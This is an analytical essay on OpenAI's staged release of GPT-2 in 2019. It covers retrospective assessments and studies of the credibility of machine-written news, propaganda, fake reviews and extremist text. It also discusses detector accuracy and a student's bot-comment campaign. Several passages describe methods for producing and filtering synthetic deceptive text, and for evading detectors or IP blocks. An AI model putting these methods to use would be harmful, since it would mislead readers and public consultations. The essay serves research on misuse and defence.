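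The record from 2019 mostly supports Brundage on this point. In his interview with 80,000 Hours on the day OpenAI announced GPT-2, he criticised the view that AI would be unimportant until it suddenly became hugely important. He saw increasing evidence of "a more sort of gradual world". In the February announcement, OpenAI likewise described its concerns as early ones that might grow over time. The staff member who feared looking like a joke expected rapid progress to continue and did not mention a jump. But most of these people worked on policy, and some of their colleagues may have thought differently.

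OpenAI's later account is partly right, because some of its staff did intend the caution as practice and expected it to look excessive. Brundage's "100%" overstates how closely the release matched iterative deployment. OpenAI had announced no increments in February, and the release resembled it only from May.

OpenAI also seems to have changed the page's wording after publishing it. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as describing "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power" and saying that it "didn't release" GPT-2. The page now has "outsized caution" and "initially didn't release". Nolan's article of 7 March already quotes "outsized", so any change probably came within days. Mowshowitz could have misquoted one sentence, but his extract from the page's list of risks also differs slightly from the present text, which makes a revision more likely. The page doesn't mention a revision.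 The new wording is more accurate about the release, since OpenAI did eventually publish the full model, and a little less blunt in suggesting that the caution was a mistake.

Both versions leave open whether the caution was excessive ex ante, judged by what OpenAI knew in February 2019, or only ex post, judged by how things turned out. Mowshowitz wrote, "The concerns look silly now, but that's hindsight." Someone who put the chance of serious misuse at 5% would have expected none in 19 cases out of 20, so a year without any is weak evidence against that estimate. To show that the caution was disproportionate ex ante, OpenAI would have to point to something its staff knew or should have known in 2019, such as how little propagandists needed cheaper text, and its 2025 page does not do so.

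Caution can still be necessary when progress is gradual. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, from MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, points out that forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the existing trend, however steep that trend is. Robert Trager, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. GPT-2 was a large step up from its predecessor, so OpenAI had some reason to divide that step into smaller ones.

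### Whether the argument proves too much

The most serious objection to this argument is that it could justify withholding almost anything. The break-even probability is C / (H × f), so a developer can make it as low as it likes by imagining a worse disaster. If the possible harm in the example is $100 billion instead of $200 million, a delay is worthwhile at a probability of 1 in 20,000. Nobody could have shown that the probability for GPT-2 was lower than that. The argument also sets no end date for the delay, since a developer that is still uncertain next month can repeat the calculation.

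Other laboratories' work shows that the worry is practical. Lowe mentions WaveNet, a system from Google's sister company DeepMind that produced very realistic human speech, and a researcher who thought DeepMind had been more responsible for not making a similar fuss. Lowe conceded that people could have made a case for withholding other laboratories' research too. Shevlane adds that language models can help governments search and classify intercepted messages, which would have been a reason to withhold BERT as well as GPT-2. Even Clark came to see a danger in this kind of reasoning, warning in the 2024 essay quoted by Willison against using imagined future risks to justify present policy.

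Defenders reply that harm is only one of the inputs. A delay prevents almost nothing if people can already get the same capability elsewhere, so a low *f* rules out delaying most models, however frightening the imagined disaster. Shevlane considers GPT-2 an unusually good candidate for a staged release on these grounds. Researchers were only just becoming able to generate such coherent text, whereas GPT-2 was little or no better than BERT at the tasks most useful for surveillance. The drawbacks of waiting also accumulate each month while the benefit shrinks as other groups catch up, so a developer that repeats the calculation honestly will eventually publish.

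A developer that may withhold a model only when it can prove that harm is imminent will end up publishing almost everything, because the proof usually comes from people misusing the model. Brundage's main complaint about OpenAI's 2025 page was that it seemed to set up this burden of proof, under which people who raise concerns are considered alarmist and need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". He called that "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems".

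This reply is persuasive about the method, but the method relies on the developer to choose the inputs honestly, and outsiders can check that only if the developer states them. OpenAI stated none of the four inputs in February, though its later updates explained which factors it had weighed and what would make it reconsider.

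## The case that the dangers were real but came later

In June 2024 Jack Clark, by then at Anthropic, looked back at OpenAI's warning in an essay in his newsletter, *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024), which Willison quoted. Clark wrote that all the uses OpenAI had predicted for language models, good and malicious, had happened, "but it mostly happened with significantly better AI systems that came out far later".

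Clark also thought the malicious uses had so far done less damage than he and his colleagues expected. People were using AI for everything on the list, but "the internet still has integrity". The most disruptive use was probably producing low-grade content to make money online, which OpenAI had not listed. Clark did not consider this malicious and attributed it to incentives that existed on the web before language models.

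Clark's view of the severity of the dangers ended up close to that of critics such as Socher and TechTalks, who doubted that machine-written text would make much difference. But he maintains that OpenAI correctly foresaw what people would do, so he still disagrees with anyone who thinks the alarm had no basis.

He gave no example of any of the four misuses and did not say when each began, so the only evidence for his "absolutely" is his word. He is well informed, but he co-wrote the original warning and so has an interest in the answer. His admissions that the harm came late and was smaller than expected are more credible, because they count against him.

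### Why the misuse came late

Clark thought he and his colleagues had imagined the wrong adversary. They had asked what an "evil OpenAI", a group with the same skills and resources as theirs, would do with the model. He wrote that few such groups exist, even in the more technical parts of intelligence agencies.

OpenAI's own monitoring in 2019 supports him. Solaiman and colleagues, including Clark, found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 on public forums, but those people showed little understanding of machine learning. Running a language model at the time required some knowledge of the field and skill with its software, so a spammer who downloaded the weights would have had no obvious way to generate phishing emails with them.

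Clark's other explanation was that misuse depends heavily on how easy the technology is to use, which follows if most people with bad intentions are not engineers. He argued that many of the annoying or disruptive uses of AI spread only once there were "dead simple interfaces" such as ChatGPT and Claude, chatbots that anyone can instruct in ordinary language. He saw the same pattern in fake images, where abuse rose after the launch of thispersondoesnotexist.com, a website that shows computer-generated faces, and later of Stable Diffusion, an image generator for which people built simple controls.

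By November 2019 Solaiman and colleagues had already warned that, because convincing messages were hard to produce, somebody had a reason to build a public service for generating text in bulk. They compared it to an app for making faked videos and to LOIC, a program that lets people with little skill flood a website with traffic. They called the threat substantial but wrote that it was "hard to predict exactly when it might occur". OpenAI had therefore identified the route to misuse within nine months of its first warning.

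However, GPT-2 had simple interfaces too. Two websites, Talk to Transformer and Write with Transformer, let anyone type a few words and have a model continue them, and people had built bots for Reddit and Discord. Solaiman and colleagues knew about all of these and still saw no significant move towards misuse. They thought it was still hard to get consistently convincing messages from a model without a person checking them. ChatGPT was both easier to use and much better at writing than GPT-2, so Clark's comparison can't show how much of the delay was due to the interface. Misuse at scale probably needed both improvements.

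### What Clark concluded

Clark concluded that people who understand a technology can often predict how others will use it, but have a poor record of predicting when, how much, and with what consequences. He thought engineers were especially likely to be wrong when they predicted what strangers around the world would do based on what they and their friends could do.

He also admitted that OpenAI had not run enough experiments. For example, it had warned that people would use language models to impersonate others online, but had not tested whether they could. He thought the research comparing synthetic news articles with real ones had been more useful because it gave the discussion some facts. He thus conceded much of EFF's complaint about the missing risk assessment.

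Clark then applied the lesson to the policy debates of 2024. He had come to prefer a few measures that would be useful in any future over ambitious ones designed for a single predicted future. He worried that governments seldom give up powers once they have them. This put him increasingly at odds with proposals to

- require a licence to develop AI systems
- make it harder and more expensive to deploy large open-source models
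- halt AI development worldwide for a time
- create new agencies whose rules would slow deployment, as he thought the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had slowed the building of reactors

He remained confident about one recommendation from the 2019 announcement, that governments should monitor the capabilities and social effects of AI more systematically, though he had forgotten the announcement included it. He wrote that significant regulation might be necessary if the technology kept improving as he expected, but he doubted that advocates of regulation had worked out its drawbacks.

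The GPT-2 episode supports the case for monitoring better than it supports the case against stronger rules. In 2019, OpenAI expected misuse sooner than it came, but Clark later made the opposite mistake. In a June 2026 podcast interview, published as The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, he said he had not expected AI to have "functionally automated all of coding by now". Forecasts of timing can be wrong in either direction, which is a reason to prepare for a wide range of dates, including early ones.

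By then, Clark was asking for considerably more than he had in 2024. In the same interview, he supported third-party testing of AI models and laws requiring developers to disclose information. He also wanted the world to have the option of slowing or, in extreme circumstances, pausing development, and told The Interview's *Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder* (2026) that the industry had a gas pedal but no "brake pedal". Testing and disclosure are forms of the monitoring he had always favoured, and an option to pause is not the same as the shutdown he had resisted in 2024.

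### Scoring a forecast without a date

Clark's verdict that OpenAI was right but early is hard to test, because the announcement gave no dates. OpenAI wrote only that it could "imagine the application of these models for malicious purposes". Even a decade without misuse would not contradict that statement, and OpenAI could still say it was right if misuse began later.

A forecaster who gives dates takes a risk that OpenAI avoided. Suppose that in 2019 a hurried forecaster thought there was a 50% chance each year that serious misuse would begin, if it had not begun already, while a patient forecaster put the chance at 10%. The probabilities they gave to five years without any serious misuse are

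hurried: 0.5⁵ ≈ 3%

patient: 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

Five years without the predicted misuse are therefore about 19 times as probable under the longer-term forecast, and observers should have become much more confident in it. But those years can't test a prediction that misuse would come eventually, because it gave no date.

Clark came closest to giving a date when he told MIT Technology Review that he gave the technology "one or two years" to mature. If the best models of February 2021 still could not write usable propaganda, he was wrong. But his forecast was about capability, so it would be correct even if no propagandist used a model that could. Clark's 2024 essay does not settle the matter, because "far later" does not specify a date either.

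Clark recalled in the essay that he and his colleagues had seen the misuse as "imminent", which is stronger than anything OpenAI wrote in the announcement. When he says the misuse came late, he means later than the staff expected. OpenAI had not published that expectation, so readers in 2019 could not have held the company to it.

OpenAI could have made its forecast testable without naming a year by tying it to a condition. For instance, it might have predicted that spammers and propagandists would adopt language models within two years of a good one becoming cheap and simple to use. If spammers had still been writing everything by hand after several years of good, cheap chatbots, that would have counted against the forecast. According to Clark, spammers did start using language models, so OpenAI deserves some credit for foreseeing the kinds of misuse.

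OpenAI's list of possible misuses does not deserve much credit as a prediction, since some people will use almost any tool that makes existing work cheaper. OpenAI also set no threshold, so a single phishing email written by a language model would make the phishing item true. A prediction of how much harm the models would do would have been much more likely to be wrong, and Clark thinks he and his colleagues expected too much harm.

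The table compares the 2019 announcement with Clark's account of what happened.

| Use of language models | Kind | Timing | Scale | Actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading news articles | Correct | No date given; later than staff expected | No amount given; less serious than staff expected | None named |
| Impersonating people online | Correct | As above | As above | None named |
| Abusive or faked social media posts | Correct | As above | Automation predicted, but no amount; less serious than staff expected | Groups already using bots, fake accounts and teams of trolls, some of them political |
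| Spam and phishing | Correct | As above | As above, including automation | None named |
| Low-grade content made for money | Not listed | No forecast | Probably the most disruptive use | People responding to ordinary incentives to make money online |

The entries for timing and scale barely vary because Clark gave one verdict on the whole list. He may be right overall but wrong about an individual item. Spam, for example, could have arrived years before convincing impersonation, and readers couldn't tell that from his account.

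The entries for actors are a little surprising, because in the one place where OpenAI described the people it was worried about, it mentioned political groups and troll teams that were already active, which are nothing like an "evil OpenAI". The mistaken assumption Clark describes was in the staff's reasoning, where outsiders could not correct it.

The omission matters most to anyone who used OpenAI's list to prepare. OpenAI did allow for "other applications we can't yet anticipate", but nobody can build a defence against an unnamed application. A search company that took the warning seriously in 2019 would have looked for propaganda and phishing, and might have given little thought to web pages that deceive nobody in particular and exist only to earn advertising money.

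Clark made a similar argument about newer dangers in his June 2026 interview. He said it had seemed odd years ago to speculate about AI systems' ability to carry out cyberattacks, but they now had that ability. "The truth wins out," he said. This argument has the same weakness as the 2019 list if the speaker counts the warnings that came true and treats all the others as early. Clark had given a more specific warning in April, one that can be checked before the end of the year. According to Semafor's *Anthropic co-founder* (2026), he said the world must "get ready" for AI that could exploit vulnerabilities in websites "within the next few months".

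### A forecast about language models and a decision about GPT-2

Even a perfect forecast of the dangers of language models would not have been a sufficient reason to withhold GPT-2. Yet in its announcement, OpenAI cited concerns about large language models in general as its reason for releasing only a much smaller version of GPT-2.

Clark's essay helps explain why the staff did not separate the risks of GPT-2 from those of its successors. They had begun to notice that language models improved steadily with size, so when they looked at GPT-2 they also saw "all the successors to it" that somebody could build by making it larger. That was a good reason to warn people about the successors, but the decision in February 2019 depended on what people would do with GPT-2 itself. If serious misuse required much better systems, as Clark now believes, publishing GPT-2 was unlikely to cause it.

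In May 2019 OpenAI judged the medium version of GPT-2 less risky than the full one. That could be true even if every version was nearly harmless, so it does not settle whether OpenAI overestimated the potential for misuse.

Clark's two explanations for the delay also weaken the case for withholding the weights. An "evil OpenAI" could have trained its own GPT-2, and people with few technical skills could have done little with the weights until somebody built them a simple, reliable service. Withholding the weights would mostly have affected the people in between, whom Solaiman and colleagues described as having moderate programming skills and being willing to build a malicious product, such as a web spam tool. Such people exist, and they could have built services for the less skilled. But they are far fewer than the general public that headline writers had in mind, and Clark himself came to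 suspect that withholding the model had mainly provoked others to replicate it.

Clark's account better supports the argument that researchers needed practice before more dangerous models arrived. That argument depends on what people did with the later models, and Clark believes people did misuse them, though with less effect than he had feared.

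## What tests in 2019 showed about GPT-2 as a tool for deception

OpenAI's February announcement included no test of whether GPT-2's text would deceive anyone. Over the next nine months, OpenAI's research partners and some independent groups showed people news stories, propaganda and product reviews written by language models and asked how believable they were. Readers mostly found them believable.

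### Hand-picked news stories

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, and Miles McCain, founder of the digital rights group Politiwatch, ran the best-known tests. They gave GPT-2 the first sentence or two of a New York Times report about the United States seizing a North Korean cargo ship and had the model write the rest. They then recruited readers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each reader rated either the original article or one of GPT-2's versions on a four-point scale from "very credible" to "not at all credible".

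In August 2019 OpenAI reported that 72% of one group had judged the synthetic articles credible, compared with 83% for the real one. The groups had only 100 to 125 readers each, so the true gap could have been anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 percentage points. In the post that released the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. Solaiman and colleagues later reported that readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time. The two larger versions scored around 75%, which was statistically similar to the real article.

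GPT-2 had human help in this test. Every synthetic article opened with genuine sentences from the New York Times. For each version of the model, Kreps and McCain generated 20 stories and kept the three or four most readable. They rejected stories that had grammatical or factual mistakes or wandered off the subject. The *Appendix* (2020) to their later journal article describes one rejected story that turned from Kim Jong Un to "a glorious Easter cake in French but not that green".

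Some of the selected stories also had obvious errors. One from the 355-million-parameter version called Congressman Ted Lieu the chairman of the "Congressional Foreign Trade Committee", which does not exist. Another said that DPRK, the abbreviation of North Korea's official name, was the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. The *Appendix* gives both as examples of the errors that the selection was meant to remove, so the rejected stories were presumably worse. Kreps and McCain opened a magazine article, reprinted in Majalla as *Not Your Father's Bots*, with the passage about Lieu and called it "complete and utter garbage". Still, about two thirds of readers had found stories of this quality credible.

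Hand-picking matters because it makes weak and strong models look alike. Suppose one model writes a convincing story 15% of the time and another does so 50% of the time. The chance of finding at least one convincing story in a batch of 20 is

weaker model: 1 − 0.85²⁰ ≈ 96%

stronger model: 1 − 0.5²⁰ ≈ 100%

The two models would score nearly the same in a survey that used only the best story from each batch. But an operation that posted every story without reading it would fail 85% of the time with the weaker model and 50% of the time with the stronger one.

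Hand-picking also takes time. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs about 24 minutes to read 20 stories of 300 words, or six to eight minutes for each one worth keeping. That is probably faster than writing them, but it still requires a person who reads English well. Kreps and McCain chose this method to imitate a propagandist with some time and a reasonable command of the language. Their first study is therefore a fair test of what a small operation with an editor could do, but not of the automated, high-volume text generation that OpenAI had warned about.

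### Stories that nobody had picked

Kreps and McCain tested automation in October 2019, less than three weeks before OpenAI released the full model. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, again from a prompt about the North Korean ship. A short program removed advertisements, newsletter invitations and unfinished final sentences, and nobody read the stories before participants did. About 200 people per version then each read a different story.

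The readers gave their story one to four points each for believability, accuracy and clarity. Kreps and McCain added up the points and converted the total to a scale of 1 to 10. The 355-million-parameter version averaged 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The first increase, of 0.65, was statistically significant, but the second, of 0.19, was not.

A score of 6.91 corresponds to an average answer of almost exactly three out of four, which meant "somewhat" on this survey. Readers therefore found the typical unselected GPT-2 story somewhat credible. This round did not include the real article, so the scores don't measure how close the model came to a journalist.

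The readers' comments help explain the scores. One reader noticed that, in a story, the United States and North Korea had fought "2 long and bitter nuclear wars". Another reader of the same version's output thought their story "seemed very well researched". Solaiman and colleagues reported that many readers noticed inaccuracies or missing sources but explained them away because the events seemed plausible. Some readers suspected fake news, but none suggested that a machine had written what they read.

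In November, OpenAI wrote that the results made it "more inclined to release" the full model, because readers found its text only slightly more credible than the previous version's. That version had been available since August, so releasing the full model would add little to what someone writing fake news about North Korea could already do.

This argument about the November decision is sound, but it doesn't show that either version was harmless. A developer could also repeat it at every stage, comparing the next model with the last one it had published. If each step is small enough, the argument never gives a reason to stop, even when the steps add up to a large increase. The total rise from the medium version to the full one was 0.84 points.

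The average could also understate the full model's value to someone who picks the best stories. Of about 200 readers for each version, 19 gave the full model's story top marks on all three questions, compared with 14 for the 774-million-parameter version, a difference that could be due to chance.

### The journal version

A year later, the peer-reviewed *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020) reported both studies and a third on political attitudes. The article disclosed that Brundage worked at OpenAI and that the company had given Kreps and McCain early access to the model under a non-disclosure agreement.

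The main results stayed the same in the journal version, but the comparison between model sizes changed. In October 2019, Kreps and McCain had written that readers found the full model more consistently credible than the 774-million-parameter version, even though the averages were close. For the journal, they compared the whole spread of scores, and the *Appendix* reports no sign of a difference (p = 0.96). If the two versions were equally credible, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 96% of the time. This result strengthens OpenAI's case for the final release, at least for unselected news stories.

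The comparison with the New York Times also became more favourable to GPT-2. OpenAI had called the synthetic articles "almost as convincing" as the real one. Kreps and colleagues, in their summary of the journal article, described the hand-picked stories from the two larger versions as equal to the Times story in credibility, and in one case more credible.

"All the News That's Fit to Fabricate" concludes in its abstract that people are "largely incapable of distinguishing" between text written by AI and by humans. Its surveys support a narrower claim, because they asked whether a story was credible, not who or what had written it. A reader can disbelieve a genuine article, or believe a machine's article while suspecting that a machine wrote it.

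### Propaganda and product reviews

Ordinary news is a demanding comparison for machine-written text, because professional journalists write it well. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) compared text written by a model called Grover with actual propaganda. Grover's largest version had the same design and number of parameters as GPT-2 but had trained only on news articles. Users could also control what Grover wrote by supplying a headline, a date and the name of a website.

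The researchers collected 100 articles from reputable news sites and 100 from known propaganda sites, then had Grover write its own versions from the headlines and other details. Three paid raters scored every article. On overall trustworthiness, the human-written propaganda averaged 2.19 out of 3 and Grover's version averaged 2.42, a difference unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01). But for ordinary news, raters preferred the human-written articles.

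Grover was trained on thousands of mainstream news sites, so it probably gave the propaganda a more professional style. Raters were asked whether each article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which encouraged them to reward that style. Grover's version was slightly less consistent with its headline, scoring 2.64 out of 3 against 2.85 for the human propaganda. Rewriting propaganda with Grover would therefore have polished it, but with some loss of control over the message. GPT-2 had no such controls, so the study is better evidence about what a specialised successor could do than about GPT-2 itself.

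Fake reviews are shorter and need less coherence. In *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) used only free software to build a system for writing them. They fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in February, on millions of Amazon reviews and separately on 560,000 Yelp reviews. They gave the model a real review and had it write 20 new ones. A second program then classified each as positive or negative and discarded those that did not match the original. About a third failed this check, which required no human reader.

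Eighty volunteers rated fake and real reviews for fluency on a five-point scale. The fake Amazon reviews averaged 3.23 and the real ones 2.95. On Yelp, the fakes averaged 3.30 and the real reviews 3.49. The volunteers also tried to pick the real review out of sets containing one real review and three fakes. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. When the fine-tuned GPT-2 had written the fakes, the volunteers succeeded 25.9% of the time on Amazon reviews and 28.3% on Yelp reviews.

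This is the clearest evidence from 2019 that GPT-2 could produce text for one of the purposes OpenAI feared. It came from the version that OpenAI had considered safe to publish, so withholding the larger versions could not have prevented that use. However, the volunteers saw only the first three sentences of each review and did not have to match it to a product. The fakes also tended to drift off topic. When the researchers supplied a complaint about a shirt with a hole in it, the model wrote about a rude store manager. A seller who wanted praise for a specific headphone model would have had to discard many more than a third of the fakes.

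### Extremist text

The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute, one of OpenAI's four partners, tested whether fine-tuning could make GPT-2 produce extremist propaganda. Its researchers collected white supremacist, jihadist Islamist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist writings and speeches. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each ideology's texts, prompted all four copies with the same opening words, and compared the results.

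The researchers could not measure ideology directly, so they counted each copy's most distinctive words and used a program to sort the texts by topic. The texts fell into clear groups that matched the four ideologies. In a report that Solaiman and colleagues reproduce, the researchers concluded that the model picked up the particular vocabulary and positions of its sources fairly quickly.

Distinctive vocabulary is weak evidence of persuasive propaganda, since a text can use an ideology's vocabulary without making a case for it. Text from the white supremacist copy argued against Christianity for several lines before returning to its usual position, and the published sample from the anarchist copy reads like a newspaper column about income inequality. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that Middlebury had also confirmed that fine-tuning tends to make GPT-2's text seem more human. But Middlebury's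 report describes no test on readers, only a plan to survey experts and the public.

The Middlebury team made a good argument that such flaws might not matter. Extremists often try to overwhelm the conversation under a popular video or forum post, and comments written for that purpose need only be roughly relevant. For the same reason, Zelikman worried more about faked comments than about fake news.

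### Detecting synthetic text

People could not reliably recognise synthetic text unaided, but software could help them. Solaiman and colleagues cite a study in which untrained readers identified synthetic text 54% of the time, barely better than chance. They reached 72% with a program called GLTR, which highlights each word according to how predictable it is.

Programs working alone did better. In November, OpenAI released a detector alongside the full model. It was built on RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. OpenAI trained the detector to tell GPT-2's output from human-written web pages, and it was right about 95% of the time in a test on 5,000 texts of each kind.

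That figure applies to favourable conditions, and a careful adversary could make them much less favourable:

- **Short texts.** Accuracy passed 90% only at about 70 words, and many social media posts are shorter than that.
- **A different sampling method.** When OpenAI trained a detector on text sampled in one way and tested it on text sampled in another, accuracy sometimes fell to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Training on more varied samples largely solved this.
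- **Fine-tuning.** After OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of an earlier detector fell to 76%.

Adelani and colleagues confirmed that fake reviews were hard to detect. Their best combination of detectors, which included OpenAI's, had an equal error rate of 22.5%, meaning it was wrong 22.5% of the time when adjusted to misjudge real and fake text equally often. Solaiman and colleagues had credited the same study with detection accuracy of up to 97%. That figure probably comes from an earlier draft, since it doesn't appear in the current version, which includes tests of OpenAI's November detector.

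A propagandist also faces a trade-off in how the program samples words. If it draws only from the 40 most probable words, people find the text harder to recognise as synthetic, but software can detect it more easily because it lacks the improbable words that human writers use fairly often. OpenAI's simplest detector identified the full model's text with 93% accuracy under this limit and 74% without it.

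Even 95% accuracy is much less useful than it sounds. Suppose a social network carries a million posts, of which 1%, or 10,000, are synthetic. A detector that is right 95% of the time about each kind will flag 9,500 of the synthetic posts. It will also wrongly flag 5% of the 990,000 human posts, which is 49,500. Only about one flagged post in six is then synthetic. In general, if the detector is right with probability *a* about each kind and a fraction *b* of posts are synthetic, the share of flags that are correct is

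a × b / (a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b))

The table applies this formula to several levels of accuracy, with 1% of posts synthetic.

| Accuracy on each kind | Synthetic posts flagged | Human posts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77.5% (the best result for fake reviews) | 7,750 | 222,750 | 3% |
| 95% (roughly OpenAI's detector) | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 99.9% | 9,990 | 990 | 91% |
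| 99.99% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |

This is why OpenAI thought a detector would probably need to be between 99.9% and 99.99% accurate in real use. A social network that deleted every post flagged by a 95% accurate detector would silence about five genuine users for each synthetic post it removed. Detection works worst when synthetic text is rare, as it was in 2019, so nobody could have found early misuse of GPT-2 simply by scanning the web for it.

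Middlebury found that Grover's detector missed most text from Middlebury's own fine-tuned models but almost never flagged human writing. Such a detector can't reliably judge single posts, but it can expose an operation that posts a lot. If it flags 2% of synthetic posts and 0.01% of human ones, a group of accounts with 1,000 posts will receive about 20 flags if a model wrote them, and most likely none if people did. Social networks can also look at who is posting, how fast and from which internet addresses, which is how they already caught human propagandists. OpenAI recommended combining detectors with this kind of evidence and with human judgement.

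Researchers disagreed about whether defenders needed access to a generator to detect its text. Zellers and colleagues found that Grover detected its own articles with 92% accuracy, while the best of the other detectors reached 73%. They argued that developers should therefore release strong generators. OpenAI, however, found that RoBERTa was better at detecting GPT-2's text than a GPT-2 model of similar size. Defenders could train such a detector on published samples, which OpenAI had released in May without releasing the larger models. OpenAI also found that training a detector on text produced with a mix of sampling methods made it better at detecting text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, such as fake Amazon reviews.

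### Whether believable text changed minds

Kreps and McCain also tested whether GPT-2 could influence opinion. In their first study, they asked readers for their view of North Korea before and after the story. Their experiment on political attitudes, in September 2019, used a more controversial subject. They took reports about Central American migrants from the left-leaning Huffington Post, the Associated Press and the right-leaning Fox News. The full model wrote new versions from the reports' first sentences, and two people ranked 20 attempts to find the best. Just over 1,500 participants read an original, a synthetic version, or a synthetic version with a warning that it might be false. They then gave their views on immigration and on a wall along the Mexican border.

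None of the stories changed participants' attitudes to immigration, and Kreps and colleagues conclude more generally in the journal article's abstract that reading such text does little to change people's policy views. Participants found the story from their own political side most credible, even though the survey did not name the news outlets. But sounding credible, the researchers wrote, "is not equivalent to persuasion or manipulation". GPT-2's writing was not the only reason the stories failed to persuade, since the genuine articles had no effect either, although its best attempt at the Associated Press story did end with an irrelevant passage about the president of Ukraine. A single news story seldom changes anyone's mind on a subject as familiar as immigration.

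This result supports critics such as Socher, who doubted that better fake text would do much damage. It doesn't settle the matter, because influence operations seldom rely on one article, and one reading of one story can't test for two effects that propagandists might seek. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, Kreps and McCain pointed out that Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran a large disinformation campaign around the 2016 US election, had tried to entrench people's existing views rather than change them. They added that a propagandist could use such a model to produce so much noise that citizens would stop listening.

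The 2019 studies support OpenAI's claim about capability more than its warning of harm. People often believed GPT-2's text, especially when it was short or somebody had selected it. But the researchers had recruited these readers, most of them for pay, to read what they were given. A propagandist would have to choose GPT-2 over other methods and then find an audience, which requires the accounts, websites and followers that TechTalks had listed.

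None of the researchers measured how much time and expertise GPT-2 would save someone producing text of a given quality, which Solaiman and colleagues named as a key consideration in judging a model's potential for misuse. An inexpensive experiment could have measured this by asking two groups of writers to produce 100 usable fake comments each, one group with GPT-2 and one without, and recording the hours each group took.

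## What GPT-2 was used for after its release

While OpenAI was deciding whether to publish the larger versions of GPT-2, it also looked for people who were misusing the versions already out. Its staff read websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate movements, and they consulted security experts and policymakers in defence and intelligence. Solaiman and colleagues sorted the people they were looking for into three tiers:

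- people with little skill or money, who might have a political motive or just be curious
- people with moderate programming skills who could build a malicious product
- "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as hackers working for a state

Solaiman and colleagues gave Tay as an example of the damage that even unskilled people can do. Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, and trolls taught it to post offensive messages. Nobody could retrain GPT-2 just by talking to it, but the researchers thought people might well prompt it to write offensive text.

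OpenAI found talk of misuse in the first two tiers but very little action. The talk followed the press coverage in February and had declined by mid-May, when OpenAI released the medium version. A few people announced explicit plans, but OpenAI saw no sign that they had the skill or resources to carry them out, and no clear case of anyone sharing malicious code. By November some people had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but they had not produced any code. OpenAI admitted on this evidence that threats from such people were less immediate than it had thought. If the press coverage prompted the talk, OpenAI's warning had attracted some of the people it was worried about.

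OpenAI knew much less about the third tier. It wrote that states and sophisticated criminals were hard to observe, that it could not devote significant resources to fighting them, and that governments and specialist companies were better placed to do so. It knew that "several governments have experimented with GPT-2", but did not say which ones or what they had tried. Those governments may only have been testing their defences.

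OpenAI's monitoring also ended too early to cover the full model. When it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" on the day it released that model, the public had had access only to the smaller versions, which it had considered safer. Judging the full model, which had worried OpenAI most, requires later records.

### Propaganda and public comments

No publicly known influence operation relied on GPT-2. In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) wanted to show that people with few resources could use language models for propaganda, and wrote that somebody had "already" piloted the idea. They cited a researcher who used a different public model to post more than 30,000 messages on the forum 4chan, and a student's experiment with GPT-2. They would probably have cited a real propaganda campaign if they had known of one.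 Goldstein also told CyberScoop that he did not want to wait until models were "deployed for influence operations at scale" before considering countermeasures, which suggests that he thought this had yet to happen.

The student was Max Weiss, a Harvard undergraduate. According to Harvard Gazette's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020), he had learned how much advocacy groups value US federal agencies' public comment periods, and realised how easily a bot could flood them. He chose a consultation on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The agency had to consider relevant comments.

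Weiss described his method in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*. He downloaded 18,896 comments on similar proposals in 17 states, replaced the place names with ones from Idaho, and fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2 on the edited comments. The model generated 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant. Between 26 and 30 October 2019, a program on an old laptop submitted them at random intervals.

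Weiss's comments made up 55% of the 1,810 that the agency received. After 897 submissions, the website stopped accepting connections from the laptop's internet address, so the program sent the rest through addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt. Weiss then asked 108 people, who had all passed a test on more obvious examples, to tell his comments from the others. They were right 49.6% of the time, about the same as chance. Weiss planned to identify his comments to the agency and withdraw them when the consultation closed.

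Weiss's figures give a rough idea of how much labour GPT-2 could save, which the laboratory tests had not measured. He set the comments' length at 75 to 100 words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would need 10 to 14 hours to read 2,082 of them, or 37 to 50 seconds for each one worth keeping. Typing 75 words at 40 words a minute takes nearly two minutes, plus time spent deciding what to say. GPT-2 would therefore have cut the writing time by at least half, not counting the time Weiss spent preparing the data.

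But campaigners could already flood a consultation without GPT-2. Weiss noted that about 21 million of the 22 million comments on net neutrality in 2017 came from programs that swapped synonyms in and out of fixed sentences. As Zelikman had pointed out, repeated wording gave such comments away, and GPT-2 could avoid it. Its main advantage to a cheat was therefore that its comments were harder to detect. A later legal review, *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*, recommended that agencies take precautions but concluded that such comments "do not represent a crisis for the regulatory state at this time".

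Weiss used the smallest version of GPT-2 and finished before OpenAI released the full model, so withholding the larger versions could not have stopped him or the fake reviews.

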